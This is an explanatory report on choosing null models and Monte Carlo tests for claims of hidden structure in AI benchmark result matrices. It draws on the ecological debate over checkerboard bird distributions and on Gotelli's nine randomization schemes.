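# Null models for claims of hidden structure in AI evaluation results

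## What is a model-by-item result matrix, and why does it need a null model?

A result matrix is a table of test outcomes, with one row per AI model and one column per test item. A cell holds 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. Evaluators use these tables to score models, and also to infer whether a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) measures one underlying ability or several, whether different models share a blind spot, and whether models or items fall into groups. But the patterns that seem to support these inferences also appear when models differ only in overall ability and items differ only in difficulty.

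A null model helps an analyst tell these situations apart. It is a rule for generating tables that keep chosen features of the real data but are otherwise random, which shows how much pattern those features produce on their own. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how to build null models for tables of species and islands, and AI evaluators now face much the same choices.

Here is a small result matrix, with invented results:

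| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Model total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |

The model total is the number of items a model passes, and the item total is the number of models that pass an item. Models B and C have the same total but pass different items, since B passes item 3 and C passes item 4. Similar differences appear in real data. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a matrix of 1,348 language models by 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, had totals only seven items apart, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives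 and Smaug did better on logic puzzles with three objects. People look for these differences in the individual cells of the matrix because they can't see them in a leaderboard score.

### Three kinds of claim

Some researchers look for a latent capability, an ability they do not observe directly but infer from how results move together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Those whole-benchmark scores are less detailed than a result matrix, but the same question arises for individual items. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) used 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam to examine whether the benchmark's eight subject domains correspond to distinct abilities.

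Others look for a shared failure mode, where models fail the same items more often than expected. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A related claim concerns which wrong answer each model gave, so testing it requires the answers themselves as well as passes and failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

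The remaining kind of claim is about clusters, which are groups of models or items with similar profiles. Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places AI models and items on a common map, after allowing for how good each model is overall and how easy each item is. Items from a navigation task formed two separate clusters, one of the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and one of the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes".

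One could make all three claims from the invented table, although a very hard item 5 and some luck on items 3 and 4 would produce the same table. Model D passes nothing that A fails, which may mean that there is one ability and A has more of it. Every model fails item 5, which may mean that they share a blind spot. B and C differ on items 3 and 4, which may mean that there are two types of model.

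The real studies do better than this because each compares its finding with a random baseline, though the baselines differ a lot. Zhu decided how many dimensions to keep by comparing the real scores with random data of the same shape, with no relationship between the columns. Luo and colleagues shuffled the correct-answer labels within each task 200 times, so that differences between tasks could not produce the result. Chen estimated how often all 67 models would fail together under a statistical model fitted to the error correlation of every pair, and got 2.3%. This baseline already allows for a great deal of shared failure, unlike Zhu's, which allows for no shared variation.

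### The Monte Carlo test

The usual way to make such a comparison is a Monte Carlo test, which replaces a theoretical calculation with a large number of random draws. It goes like this:

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that measures the pattern of interest, and compute it on the real table. For shared failure between two models, it could be the number of co-failures, the items that both models fail.
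2. Choose a null model and use it to generate B random tables, say 999.
3. Compute the same statistic on each random table, and count how many reach or exceed the real value. Call that number k.
4. Compute the p-value, p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

A small p-value means the null model rarely generates as much pattern as the real table contains. By convention, researchers often reject the null when p is 0.05 or less.

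Many people leave out the added ones and report k/B, which is a mistake. If the null model is true, the real table is just one more draw from it, so the real value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 values (ignoring ties). Every k from 0 to B therefore has probability 1/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) work out the consequences in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 random tables and a threshold of 0.05, an analyst using k/B rejects the null model when k is 0 or 1. This happens 2 times in 21 when the null model is true, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

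More random tables shrink this error, but it matters again when an analyst runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if there are no real effects, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. A matrix with 1,348 models has 907,878 pairs of models, so testing every pair for shared failures with k/B and 1,000 random tables could produce around 900 zeros by chance. The correct formula avoids zeros, but its p-values can never fall below 1/(B + 1). With the simplest correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs, an analyst would need more than 18 million random tables before any pair could pass.

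When there are few random tables, adding more can make the test less likely to find anything, a problem that *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) examines. With 19 random tables, a real table passes the 0.05 threshold only if it beats all 19. With 30, it must beat all 30, which is harder. Using 999 tables avoids the problem because 5% of 1,000 is a whole number.

An analyst makes a Type I error by reporting structure that doesn't exist and a Type II error by missing structure that does. The power of a test is its probability of detecting structure of a stated size. The size must be stated because any test will detect a large enough effect. In *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, a review of the ecological work, Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) describe a trade-off between the two errors. A null model that keeps too few features of the data leads to Type I errors, and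 one that keeps too many leads to Type II errors. They also warn that rejecting a null hypothesis does not establish the favored alternative unless those two are the only possibilities. In AI evaluation, there are almost always other possibilities.

### Two models and a hundred items

Suppose two models each fail 20 items on a 100-item test, and 8 of the failed items are the same for both. Do the models share a flaw?

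The model-totals null keeps each model's total and treats all items as equally hard. Shuffling each model's passes and failures across the 100 items generates a random table. Each model then fails any given item with probability 0.2, and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected number of co-failures is 4. The variance is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 80/99, or about 2.59, where the last factor appears because each model fails exactly 20 items. The standard deviation is about 1.61, so 8 co-failures lie about 2.5 standard deviations above expectation. Shuffling produces 8 or more about 1.8% of the time. In a run with 999 random tables, k would be near 18 and p near 0.019, which many analysts would report as a shared failure mode.

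Now suppose that 50 of the items are so easy that neither model ever fails them, and that each model fails each of the 50 hard items with probability 0.4, independently of the other model. Each model still fails 20 items on average. Both models fail a given hard item with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so we expect 8 co-failures over the 50 hard items. Across all 100 items, the correlation between the two models' errors is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25, solely because the same items are hard for both models.

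The general rule comes from software engineering, where people once hoped that independently written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that they do so only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result with a short formula. Call the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on an input the difficulty of that input. Then

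P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

In the example, half the items have difficulty 0 and half have 0.4, so the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04. Adding the variance to the squared mean, also 0.04, gives 0.08, so both models fail on 8 items in 100 on average, twice the 4 expected if failures were independent. One model's failure is evidence that the item is hard, so the other model is more likely to fail too. The effect can be far larger than a doubling. In a toy case that Littlewood and colleagues work through, a single program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together about 110 times as often as independence would imply.

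An analyst who knew which fifty items were hard could use a null model that shuffles each model's failures only among those fifty. The expected number of co-failures is then 8, and 61% of random tables have at least 8, so p is about 0.61. The result is no longer significant, although the data and the test statistic are unchanged.

At the 0.05 threshold, the model-totals test rejects whenever there are 8 or more co-failures. If differences in item difficulty fully explained the co-failures and each model failed exactly 20 items, an analyst who took every rejection as evidence of a shared flaw would therefore raise a false alarm that same 61% of the time, even though the test's nominal error rate is 5%. The rejections are correct, because the null hypothesis that the models fail independently on equally hard items is false. The analyst's mistake is to conclude that the models share a flaw when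 item difficulty could also explain the result.

The same test can also miss a real shared flaw. Suppose all the items are equally hard again, but a shared flaw makes both models fail the same 4 items, while each model's other 16 failures fall at random among the remaining 96. The two models will reach 8 co-failures only about 26% of the time. This is the test's power against a flaw of this size, so it misses the flaw about three times in four.

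If the null model preserves too much of the real table, the test can't detect anything. Suppose an analyst comparing two models doesn't know which items are hard, and so keeps every item total exactly as it is. An item total of 0 means that both models failed, so fixing the item totals also fixes the number of co-failures. Every random table will then have as many co-failures as the real one, and p will always equal 1. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove more generally that for any pattern of agreement between models, however strong, some null model with enough hidden variables makes the models look independent.

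To choose a null model, an analyst must decide what counts as already explained, which can't be determined from the data alone. Jo and colleagues argue that this decision should come from a theory of how the results arose. It also depends on how the claim will be used. If the claim is that two models picked up the same flaw from their training data, item difficulty is a rival explanation, so the null model should include it. But if an engineer wants to use the second model to catch the first one's mistakes, the overlap matters whatever its cause, because both models fail those 8 items and no method of choosing between their answers will produce a correct one.

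## What did ecologists argue about when they randomized species tables?

Ecologists also had to decide what counts as already explained, and they argued about it for forty years. Their tables resemble result matrices, with a row for each species, a column for each island, and a 1 wherever a species lives on an island. In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond proposed a set of "assembly rules" for the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Under the rule that attracted the most attention, some pairs of species never live on the same island. Diamond attributed this to competition, with each species keeping the other off the islands it occupies, and compared the resulting map to a checkerboard.

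One such pair is the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove (*Macropygia nigrirostris*) and Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove (*M. mackinlayi*), which have similar bodies and ways of life. In *Binary matrices and checkerboard distributions of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago*, Collins, Simberloff and Connor (2011) examined 31 of the islands. The bar-tailed dove lives on 5 of them and Mackinlay's on 15, and no island has both. Diamond argued that the bar-tailed dove keeps Mackinlay's off the larger islands.

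In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that some pairs of species would never meet even if every species settled islands independently. For example, one of the archipelago's hawks lives on a single island and another lives on 15, so if all 31 islands are equally likely, there is a 16 in 31 chance (52%) that they don't overlap. To find out how many checkerboards to expect by chance, Connor and Simberloff generated random tables that kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. This is the both-totals null, which ecologists call fixed-fixed. Fout, Fosdick and Hitt (2020), in *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices*, describe a further constraint, which allowed each species only on islands of about the same size as those it really occupies.

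Connor and Simberloff found that many real tables looked like the random ones, and concluded that nobody could infer assembly rules from such patterns. But they had tested faunas from outside the Bismarck Archipelago, including the birds of Vanuatu. The Bismarck records that Collins and colleagues later used became available only in 2001, when Diamond and Ernst Mayr published them in a book.

The cuckoo-doves are a much stronger case than the hawks. If all islands were equally likely, the two doves would share no island with probability C(16,5)/C(31,5), or about 2.6%. Collins and colleagues generated 1,000 random tables with both sets of totals fixed, and none contained a checkerboard between any of the three *Macropygia* species. The formula from the previous section gives p = 1/1,001.

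Keeping the island totals makes the doves' separation more surprising because a random table then puts most species on the species-rich islands, where they are likely to meet. In the earlier example of two AI models, allowing for item difficulty made the result less surprising because that claim was about overlap.

### Can the totals hide competition?

Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that competition could already have influenced the totals. If a competitor has driven a species off most of its islands, the species' low total is part of the evidence for competition, and a null model that fixes the total takes that evidence as given. In 1984 Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect, because the null model reflects the process the analyst is trying to detect.

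Suppose two species could each live on any of ten islands. If they compete on equal terms and end up with five islands each, never sharing one, a shuffle that keeps each species' number of islands will reproduce this separation once in C(10,5) = 252 tries on average. If one species is the stronger competitor and takes nine islands, leaving one for the other, the shuffle will reproduce the separation one time in ten, so the test doesn't reject the null model at the 0.05 threshold. The weaker species has lost nine islands to competition instead of five, but the test gives weaker evidence that competition occurred.

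The objection is correct, but dropping the totals creates other problems. If the random tables ignore that some islands are larger and richer than others, that difference will show up as structure. Connor and Simberloff also warned in 1983 that looser rules can produce tables with empty islands or with species that live nowhere. And the table doesn't record how widespread a species would have been without its competitor, so shuffling it can't recover that number.

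In a supplement to their paper, Collins and colleagues cite Mayr and Diamond's observation that the bar-tailed dove also avoids small islands off the New Guinea coast, where it lives without Mackinlay's dove. This suggests that the bar-tailed dove prefers the habitat on large islands, which could explain why it is missing from small islands in the Bismarcks. It doesn't explain why Mackinlay's dove is missing from the large islands there, the absence that Diamond attributed to competition.

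Critics also argued that fixing both sets of totals prevents the random tables from differing enough from the real one. This is true of a table with only two species. If every island has exactly one of them, every random table with the same totals is also a perfect checkerboard. Fixing the item totals fixed the co-failures of two AI models in the same way.

Larger tables can be rearranged in more ways, and the Bismarck table was large enough for the test to reject the null model. Among its 154 species, 1,516 pairs never shared an island, compared with an average of 1,221 in the random tables (standard deviation 97, p = 0.003). One rejection doesn't show how often the test misses real structure, so later studies measured this with artificial tables. One of them, *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000), compared nine null models and found that those that fixed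 each species' total were not prone to false alarms.

### A few pairs among thousands

Diamond and Gilpin also objected to the test statistic, which counted checkerboards across the whole table. A table with 154 species has 11,781 pairs, and most of them, such as a hawk and a sunbird, have no reason to compete. If competition occurs only within guilds, which are groups of species that use similar resources, the many irrelevant pairs obscure the relevant ones. They called this the dilution effect. Colwell and Winkler likewise wrote that including distant relatives "simply drowns out the signal with noise".

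The Bismarck data support them. About 98% of the checkerboards that Collins and colleagues counted were between species from different genera. The other 27 were between species of the same genus, about twice the average of 13.2 in the random tables. The extra 14 amount to only a seventh of a standard deviation in the whole-table count, so a whole-table test would almost certainly have missed them if they had been the only structure in the data. When Collins and colleagues counted only pairs within a genus, the standard deviation fell to 3.6, and the same excess was highly significant (p < 0.001).

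They still randomized the whole table and changed only what they counted. Restricting the count to related species or guilds, as the critics wanted, has since become standard.

An analyst who chooses the groups after looking at the checkerboards can produce an excess within groups by putting species that form checkerboards together. Collins and colleagues point out that Diamond never published quantitative criteria for the Bismarck guilds. They also cite a field study of seven fruit pigeons in Queensland, where the birds differed by degrees on many variables and didn't divide neatly into guilds. Genera are a cruder grouping, but taxonomists don't define them by which birds share an island.

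### Non-random, but why?

Ecologists in the early dispute did not separate the question of whether the birds' distribution was non-random from the question of whether competition had caused it. The Bismarck analysis found that the distribution was non-random, which favored Diamond. It did not settle whether competition was the cause, because an excess of checkerboards would also be expected if species prefer different habitats, or if new species form in separate places and stay there.

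The archipelago has four main island groups, separated by barriers that many birds rarely cross. To test part of the geographical explanation, Collins and colleagues generated another 1,000 random tables in which each species could occur only in the island groups where it really lives. The expected number of checkerboards within genera rose from 13.2 to 19.5, which accounts for a little under half of the original excess. The observed number, 27, was still significantly higher (p = 0.008), and the cuckoo-doves still never formed a checkerboard in the random tables.

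They then removed the "supertramps", Diamond's term for species found only on islands with few other species. Without the birds that Mayr and Diamond classed as supertramps, 11 checkerboards within genera remained, against an expected 12.2, so there was no excess. But in Diamond's theory, competitors confine supertramps to species-poor islands. If so, removing supertramps also removes the best examples of competition, including Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove. Collins and colleagues accept that competition may confine some supertramps, and call this a hypothesis still to be tested.

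They also examined each of the 27 pairs and judged that barriers, past geography or the species' order of arrival could plausibly explain 20 of them. In their account, the two cuckoo-dove species split recently from a common ancestor, mostly while living apart, and the bar-tailed dove arrived later and may not have had time to reach more islands. Both this account and competition are reasonable explanations, and we can't tell from the table which is right.

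Part of the trouble is that the table doesn't record where the islands are. If one species lives only in the east of an archipelago and another only in the west, their rows can be identical to those of two species scattered among each other's islands. Diamond's checkerboards required the species to be scattered this way, since species at opposite ends of an archipelago may never have met. In *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013) took location into account. They counted a pair as a true checkerboard only if the two species never shared an island, occurred in at least one of the same island groups, and had ranges that overlapped more than expected by chance. They defined a species' range as the smallest convex shape around all of its islands.

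In the Bismarcks, two pairs within genera had more overlap than the random average, but neither passed a significance threshold of 0.2, which the researchers had set leniently to avoid missing real cases. They found no such pairs in Vanuatu or the Solomon Islands. They estimated that their test had a 54% chance of detecting a single true checkerboard within a genus in the Bismarcks, and a 75% chance of detecting three. A few could therefore have gone undetected, but a widespread pattern of the kind Diamond proposed is unlikely. Connor and Simberloff also accepted some of the blame for the long confusion, since they had introduced a table that leaves out geography.

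The cuckoo-doves failed the overlap test. In 2015 Diamond and two colleagues objected that the analysis should have used each species' whole range instead of one archipelago at a time, and offered a map of the two doves as evidence of competition. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015), in a reply also titled *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions*, answered that Diamond had reached the original conclusion in 1975 by looking at a map, and that nobody had done the statistical analysis for whole ranges. They hadn't done it themselves, but doubted that it would change the result.

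Diamond's side also complained that the analysis ignored vagrants, birds that turn up on an island without settling there. Connor and colleagues replied that a vagrant may fail to settle for many reasons, such as unsuitable habitat, predators or too few companions. That is true, but sightings of vagrants would still be evidence against one rival explanation, that the species has never reached the island.

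In 2020 Guillaume Blanchet and colleagues argued that co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interaction. It can even suggest the wrong kind of interaction. Holt's *Reflections on the Challenge of Inferring Ecological Interactions from Spatial Data* describes a study of desert rodents in which a co-occurrence index indicated that the species benefited each other, although experiments had shown that they harmed each other.

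One reason is that species affect each other through third parties. Barbier, Bunin and Leibold (2025), in *Getting more by asking for less*, work this out for a standard model of competition. In that model, when all species have settled into stable numbers,

K_i + Σ_j A_ij N_j = 0 for every species i,

where N_j is the abundance of species j, K_i is the abundance that species i would reach alone, and A_ij is the direct effect of species j on species i. Each species limits itself with strength A_ii = −1. Solving for the abundances gives N = VK, where V = −A⁻¹ contains the net effects, which include every indirect route.

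Suppose species 1 and 3 have no direct effect on each other, but each competes with species 2 at half strength, so that A₁₂ = A₂₁ = A₂₃ = A₃₂ = −0.5. Inverting the matrix gives V₁₃ = 0.5. This means that if conditions improve enough for species 3 to gain one unit of abundance when living alone, and all three species survive together, species 1 gains half a unit because species 3 suppresses their shared competitor. Species 1 and 3 will tend to be abundant in the same places, as if they were helping each other. The effect is zero on an island without species 2.

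Barbier and colleagues simulated 20 species on a grid of 4,096 patches to test whether an analyst could recover the species' direct effects on each other from their distributions. They made the task easier than it would be in nature by keeping each direct effect the same everywhere and assuming good knowledge of which environments each species preferred. Even so, they could recover the effects for particular pairs accurately only under very restrictive assumptions, though they could estimate the average and variance across all pairs much more reliably. This partly answers Blanchet and colleagues, because it suggests that a species table may contain usable information about the overall strength of competition even if an analyst can't tell from it which species compete. The simulated communities were mainly competitive and had stable populations, so the result may not hold for others.

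Another response is to build the known causes into the null model. Diamond had complained that Connor and Simberloff ignored factors such as species' differing ability to spread. Fout and colleagues keep both sets of totals but give each cell a weight for how likely that species is to live on that island. A table's probability is then proportional to the product of the weights of its occupied cells. An analyst could use this model to test whether the doves' separation goes beyond what habitat and distance predict. The test would need good weights, which have to come from outside the table.

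### What carries over to AI results

Most of this argument still applies if we replace species with AI models and islands with test items. Rejecting the both-totals null means that models and items interact in some way the totals don't explain. The cause might be a shared gap in training data, a wrong answer key, or a question format that some models handle badly. Pass-and-fail results leave out the items' wording and the models' history, much as the species table left out the map, so an evaluator who wants to know the cause will need to keep those records too.

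AI evaluation has a close counterpart to the Narcissus effect. If most models share a flaw that makes them fail an item, the item's total drops, and the flaw looks like ordinary difficulty under a null model that keeps item totals. Dilution is also a problem, because the matrix that Luo and colleagues analyzed has so many pairs of models that an average over all of them could easily hide a flaw shared by a few. Evaluators can instead count only pairs from the same company or with the same base model, as long as they choose those pairs before looking at the failures.

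The analogy is weaker for the columns. Islands exist whether or not ecologists study them, but test designers write the items and decide which to keep, and this can create patterns. Suppose two models each pass half of 100 items, independently of each other, so that both pass 25, both fail 25, and exactly one passes each of the other 50. The designer then removes the 25 items that both models pass because they seem too easy. Each model now fails 50 of the remaining 75 items, and shuffling would give about 50 × 50/75 ≈ 33 co-failures. The actual number is still 25, more than four standard deviations lower. The designer's filter produces this whole gap, but it looks like evidence that each model makes up for the other's weaknesses. Near-duplicate items cause the opposite problem, because two models that both fail one version will probably both fail the rest, so a single coincidence is counted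 many times.

The rows also differ, because AI models can be much more closely related than bird species that share ancestors. Developers can copy a model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) in days, so a result matrix may contain ten slightly different versions of one model. A both-totals test will then very likely reject, because ten nearly identical rows rarely arise by chance, but it will have detected only the copying. The copies also distort the item totals, since an item that the original model fails will usually lose ten passes instead of one and look harder than it is for the other models. Ecologists expected related species to avoid each other, whereas related AI models tend to fail together, so relatedness is a rival explanation for most claims about shared failures. It can be hard to rule out because developers don't always disclose what they built a model from.

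AI models also don't compete for items. One model's failure doesn't cause another's, so if two models fail together more often than item difficulty predicts, the excess is due either to chance or to something that affected both, such as shared training data or a third model whose outputs developers used to train both.

Evaluators have a large advantage over ecologists in finding out what caused a pattern. Ecologists can rarely remove a bird species from an island to see whether its rival moves in, but a developer who suspects that some training data caused a shared failure can train one copy of a small model with the data and one without it, then give both the same test.

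## Which randomizations are available, and what does each one keep?

An evaluator has to show that a pattern exists before looking for its cause, and the answer can depend on which random tables they use for comparison. Gotelli's study of nine null models arranges them in a three-by-three grid, with three ways to treat the AI models' total passes and the same three ways to treat the items' totals. "Fixed" means that every random table keeps each total exactly. "Equiprobable" means that the null ignores the totals and gives every model, or every item, the same chance of receiving a pass. "Proportional" means that a model or item with twice as many passes in the real table has twice the chance of receiving each pass, but its total can vary between random tables.

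In the table below, m is the number of models, n the number of items and N the number of passes in the whole matrix. For each cell, a is the number of passes for its model and b the number of passes for its item. The labels SIM1 to SIM9 are Gotelli's.

| Null | Model totals | Item totals | Chance that the first pass lands in the cell | What the null assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM1 | equiprobable | equiprobable | 1/(mn) | Models are equally able and items equally hard |
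| SIM2 (model-totals null) | fixed | equiprobable | 1/n | Models differ, items are equally hard |
| SIM3 (item-totals null) | equiprobable | fixed | 1/m | Items differ, models are equally able |
| SIM4 | fixed | proportional | b/N | Both differ, and item totals are only estimates |
| SIM5 | proportional | fixed | a/N | Both differ, and model totals are only estimates |
| SIM6 | equiprobable | proportional | b/(mN) | As SIM3, but item totals are only estimates |
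| SIM7 | proportional | equiprobable | a/(nN) | As SIM2, but model totals are only estimates |
| SIM8 | proportional | proportional | ab/N² | Both differ, and all totals are only estimates |
| SIM9 (both-totals null) | fixed | fixed | no simple formula | Both differ, and all totals are given |

SIM2 and SIM4 fill the table one model at a time, so their formulas give the chance within that model's row. SIM3 and SIM5 fill it one item at a time. All nine nulls also assume that nothing else connects particular models with particular items, which is the assumption an evaluator usually wants to test.

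The grid depends on the table's orientation. Ecologists usually study pairs of species, which are the rows of their tables. For questions about pairs of models, the rows should therefore be models and the columns items, as in the table above. For questions about pairs of items, such as whether two items measure the same skill, the rows should be items and the columns models. Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in their review, *Nestedness in complex networks*, that swapping a table's rows and columns exchanges SIM2 with SIM3, SIM4 with SIM5, and SIM6 with SIM7. Many evaluators store their results with models in columns. If they run SIM2 in an ecology program without first swapping the rows and columns, they will keep the item totals and lose the model totals.

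In result matrices, the proportional nulls keep totals on average, as Mariani and colleagues describe, but only roughly when passes are common. A cell can hold only one pass, so when the program draws a cell that is already full, it draws again, and some of the strong models' passes go to weaker ones. In the invented table at the start of this report, model A passes items 1 to 4 and no model passes item 5. SIM8 gives item 5 no chance of a pass, so in a random table A can never have more than four passes and will sometimes have fewer, which puts its average below its real total of four.

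A popular variant has a stronger effect of the same kind. It marks each cell as a pass with a probability halfway between the model's pass rate and the item's pass rate. If the average model passes 60 of 100 items, a model that passed 90 in the real data will pass only 75 on average in the random tables. Other methods keep each model's and each item's average pass rate across the random tables exactly equal to the observed rate, and they lead to the Rasch model.

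### One small table under all nine nulls

Suppose that four models take a test with four items and produce these results:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There seem to be two types of model. The test statistic is the number of pairs of models that have no passed item in common. Here it is 4, because neither A nor B shares a passed item with C or D. There are few enough random tables to list them all, so the p-value is the share of tables with a statistic of 4 or more. The list already includes the real table, so the 1s in the Monte Carlo formula are not needed.

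Under the model-totals null, each model can pass any two of the four items in 6 ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 tables. A table reaches 4 only if two models pass the same two items and the other two pass the remaining two. There are 3 ways to split the items into two pairs and 6 ways to assign the models to them, so 18 tables reach 4, and p = 18/1,296, or about 0.014.

The both-totals null also requires two passes for every item. Only 90 of the 1,296 tables meet this condition. The same 18 tables are among them, so p = 18/90 = 0.20.

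Neither p-value is wrong. They are related by

18/1,296 = (90/1,296) × (18/90).

The first factor on the right, about 0.07, is the probability that four equally hard items all get exactly two passes. The second is the probability of two opposite groups given those totals. The probability under the model-totals null includes both factors, while the probability under the both-totals null is only the second, because that null holds the item totals fixed.

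The choice between them depends on why the totals are even. If the test designer kept only items that exactly half the models passed, the totals would be even whether or not there were two types of model, so 0.20 is the right answer. But if the designer generated all four items from one template, changing only the numbers, and kept every one, it is reasonable to assume that the items are equally hard. The existence of two types of model would then also explain the even totals, so the evenness is part of the evidence and 0.014 is the better answer.

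The p-value of 0.20 is also weak evidence against the claim that there are two types of model, because it is the smallest value the test could have produced. The statistic is 2 in the other 72 tables, so with these totals a test against the both-totals null can never reject at the 0.05 threshold.

Every total in this table is 2, so "proportional" and "equiprobable" mean the same thing here, and SIM4 gives the same answer as SIM2. SIM1, SIM6, SIM7 and SIM8 all place eight passes anywhere in the sixteen cells, which can be done in 12,870 ways. The statistic reaches 4 in 216 of them, so p is about 0.017. SIM3 and SIM5 keep only the item totals. They allow 1,296 tables, including the same 216, so p is about 0.17. In this example, the result depends mainly on whether the null fixes the item totals.

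It also depends on whether the analyst keeps SIM3 tables with an empty row or column, which ecologists call degenerate. In 174 of the 216 tables, at least one model passes nothing and so has no passed item in common with any other. Some ecologists discard degenerate tables. Doing so here leaves 978 tables, of which 42 reach the statistic, and p falls to 0.043. Gotelli found that degenerate tables usually mattered much less than the choice of null, but that was with larger tables.

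With only two models, fixing the item totals also fixes the number of co-failures. In a larger table it fixes the sum of co-failures over all pairs of models, because b models that pass an item form b(b − 1)/2 pairs that share the pass, and the same count works for failures. In all 90 tables above, the shared passes add up to 4. The both-totals null can therefore test whether co-failures are concentrated in some pairs, but not whether models fail together more than expected overall. A similar problem arose with nestedness, the tendency of species-poor islands to hold only species that richer islands also have. Mariani and colleagues describe a measure of nestedness that adds up the number of species each pair of islands has in common. The totals alone determine this sum, so it can't be tested against a null that fixes both sets of totals.

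### When the choice reverses the result

Changing the null can reverse the direction of a finding in a real table. Gotelli applied all nine nulls to a table of West Indies finches, with 17 species and 19 islands, using the C-score. For two species, the C-score is the number of islands that only the first occupies multiplied by the number that only the second occupies. The table's C-score is the average over all pairs, so it is high when species tend to avoid each other.

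The finches' C-score was 3.79. Under the three nulls that fix each species' total occurrences, the expected score was between 2.5 and 2.9, so the finches seemed to avoid each other (p < 0.001). Under the other six nulls, the expected score was between 5.1 and 7.3, so they seemed to avoid each other less than chance would predict. This is probably because a species living on almost every island overlaps with nearly all the others and adds little to the score. Nulls that let the species' totals change move some of that species' occurrences to rarer species, which raises the expected score.

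A different statistic, the number of pairs of finches that never shared an island, gave the opposite pattern. The observed count of 91 was significantly higher than expected under the six nulls that let the species' totals change, but not under the three that fix them.

Differences in ability cause the same problem for an evaluator who studies pairs of AI models. If the null doesn't fix each model's total, the test may detect only that some models are better than others. For questions about pairs of species, Gotelli recommends always fixing the species' totals and choosing how to treat the sites based on how the data were collected.

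Gotelli's other example was a set of 25 ant traps in an open field, 13 of which caught nothing. The ants' C-score was significantly high under SIM4 (p = 0.007) but not under SIM2 (p = 0.68). SIM4 never puts an ant in a trap that was empty in the data, so it crowds all the species into the other 12 traps and makes them overlap. Gotelli considered SIM2 more appropriate because the traps were all alike, and some would be empty by chance. Test items generated from a single template are similar to these traps, but most benchmarks are more like an archipelago because they mix easy and hard items on purpose.

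### Shuffles outside the grid

The nine nulls use only the totals in the table. EcoSimR, a software package for ecologists, also has a tenth, which takes row and column weights from outside the table. An evaluator could weight each item by how often people, or models outside the study, pass it. A flaw shared by the models in the study would then not make an item look harder than it is, which reduces the Narcissus effect.

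Another randomization shuffles the models' names within each question, which keeps the question's difficulty and removes any consistent difference between models. Li and Ni (2026) used it in *Measured or Real?* to check their method for ranking language models. They tested 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of science exam questions, and 11 of those models on three other benchmarks, using 32 versions of the prompt for every question. When they shuffled the names, they kept each model's 32 results on a question together. They made 200 shuffled datasets for each benchmark, and the method wrongly found at least one difference between models in 5.0% to 7.0% of them, close to the intended 5%.

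The shuffle moved whole records because a model's 32 results on one question are far from independent. If each prompt version had been shuffled separately, a question that a model happened to do well on would no longer have counted up to 32 times in its favor. Chance differences between models would then have been smaller in the shuffled data than in real data.

When each model has only one result per item, swapping names is the same as the item-totals null, and it tests whether the models differ at all. Swapping changes nothing on items where two models agree, so only the disagreements matter, and each is equally likely to favor either model. If model A passes 10 more items than model B on a 100-item test, they might disagree on 30 items, with A winning 20. A split at least that uneven happens about 10% of the time under the null. If they disagree on only 10 items and A wins them all, the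 gap is still 10 items, but such a split happens only 0.2% of the time, so the gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

Swapping model names is a poor test for shared flaws. Two weak models will fail many of the same items just because they each fail a lot of items. After the swap, every model is about average, so the weak pair will seem to fail together more often than expected.

A restricted permutation shuffles results only within groups, such as the items of one task, so it keeps any differences between groups. Earlier examples include shuffling failures only among the fifty hard items, and Luo and colleagues' shuffling of answer labels within each task. The model-totals null and name swapping are also restricted permutations, since the former shuffles cells within each model and the latter shuffles them within each item.

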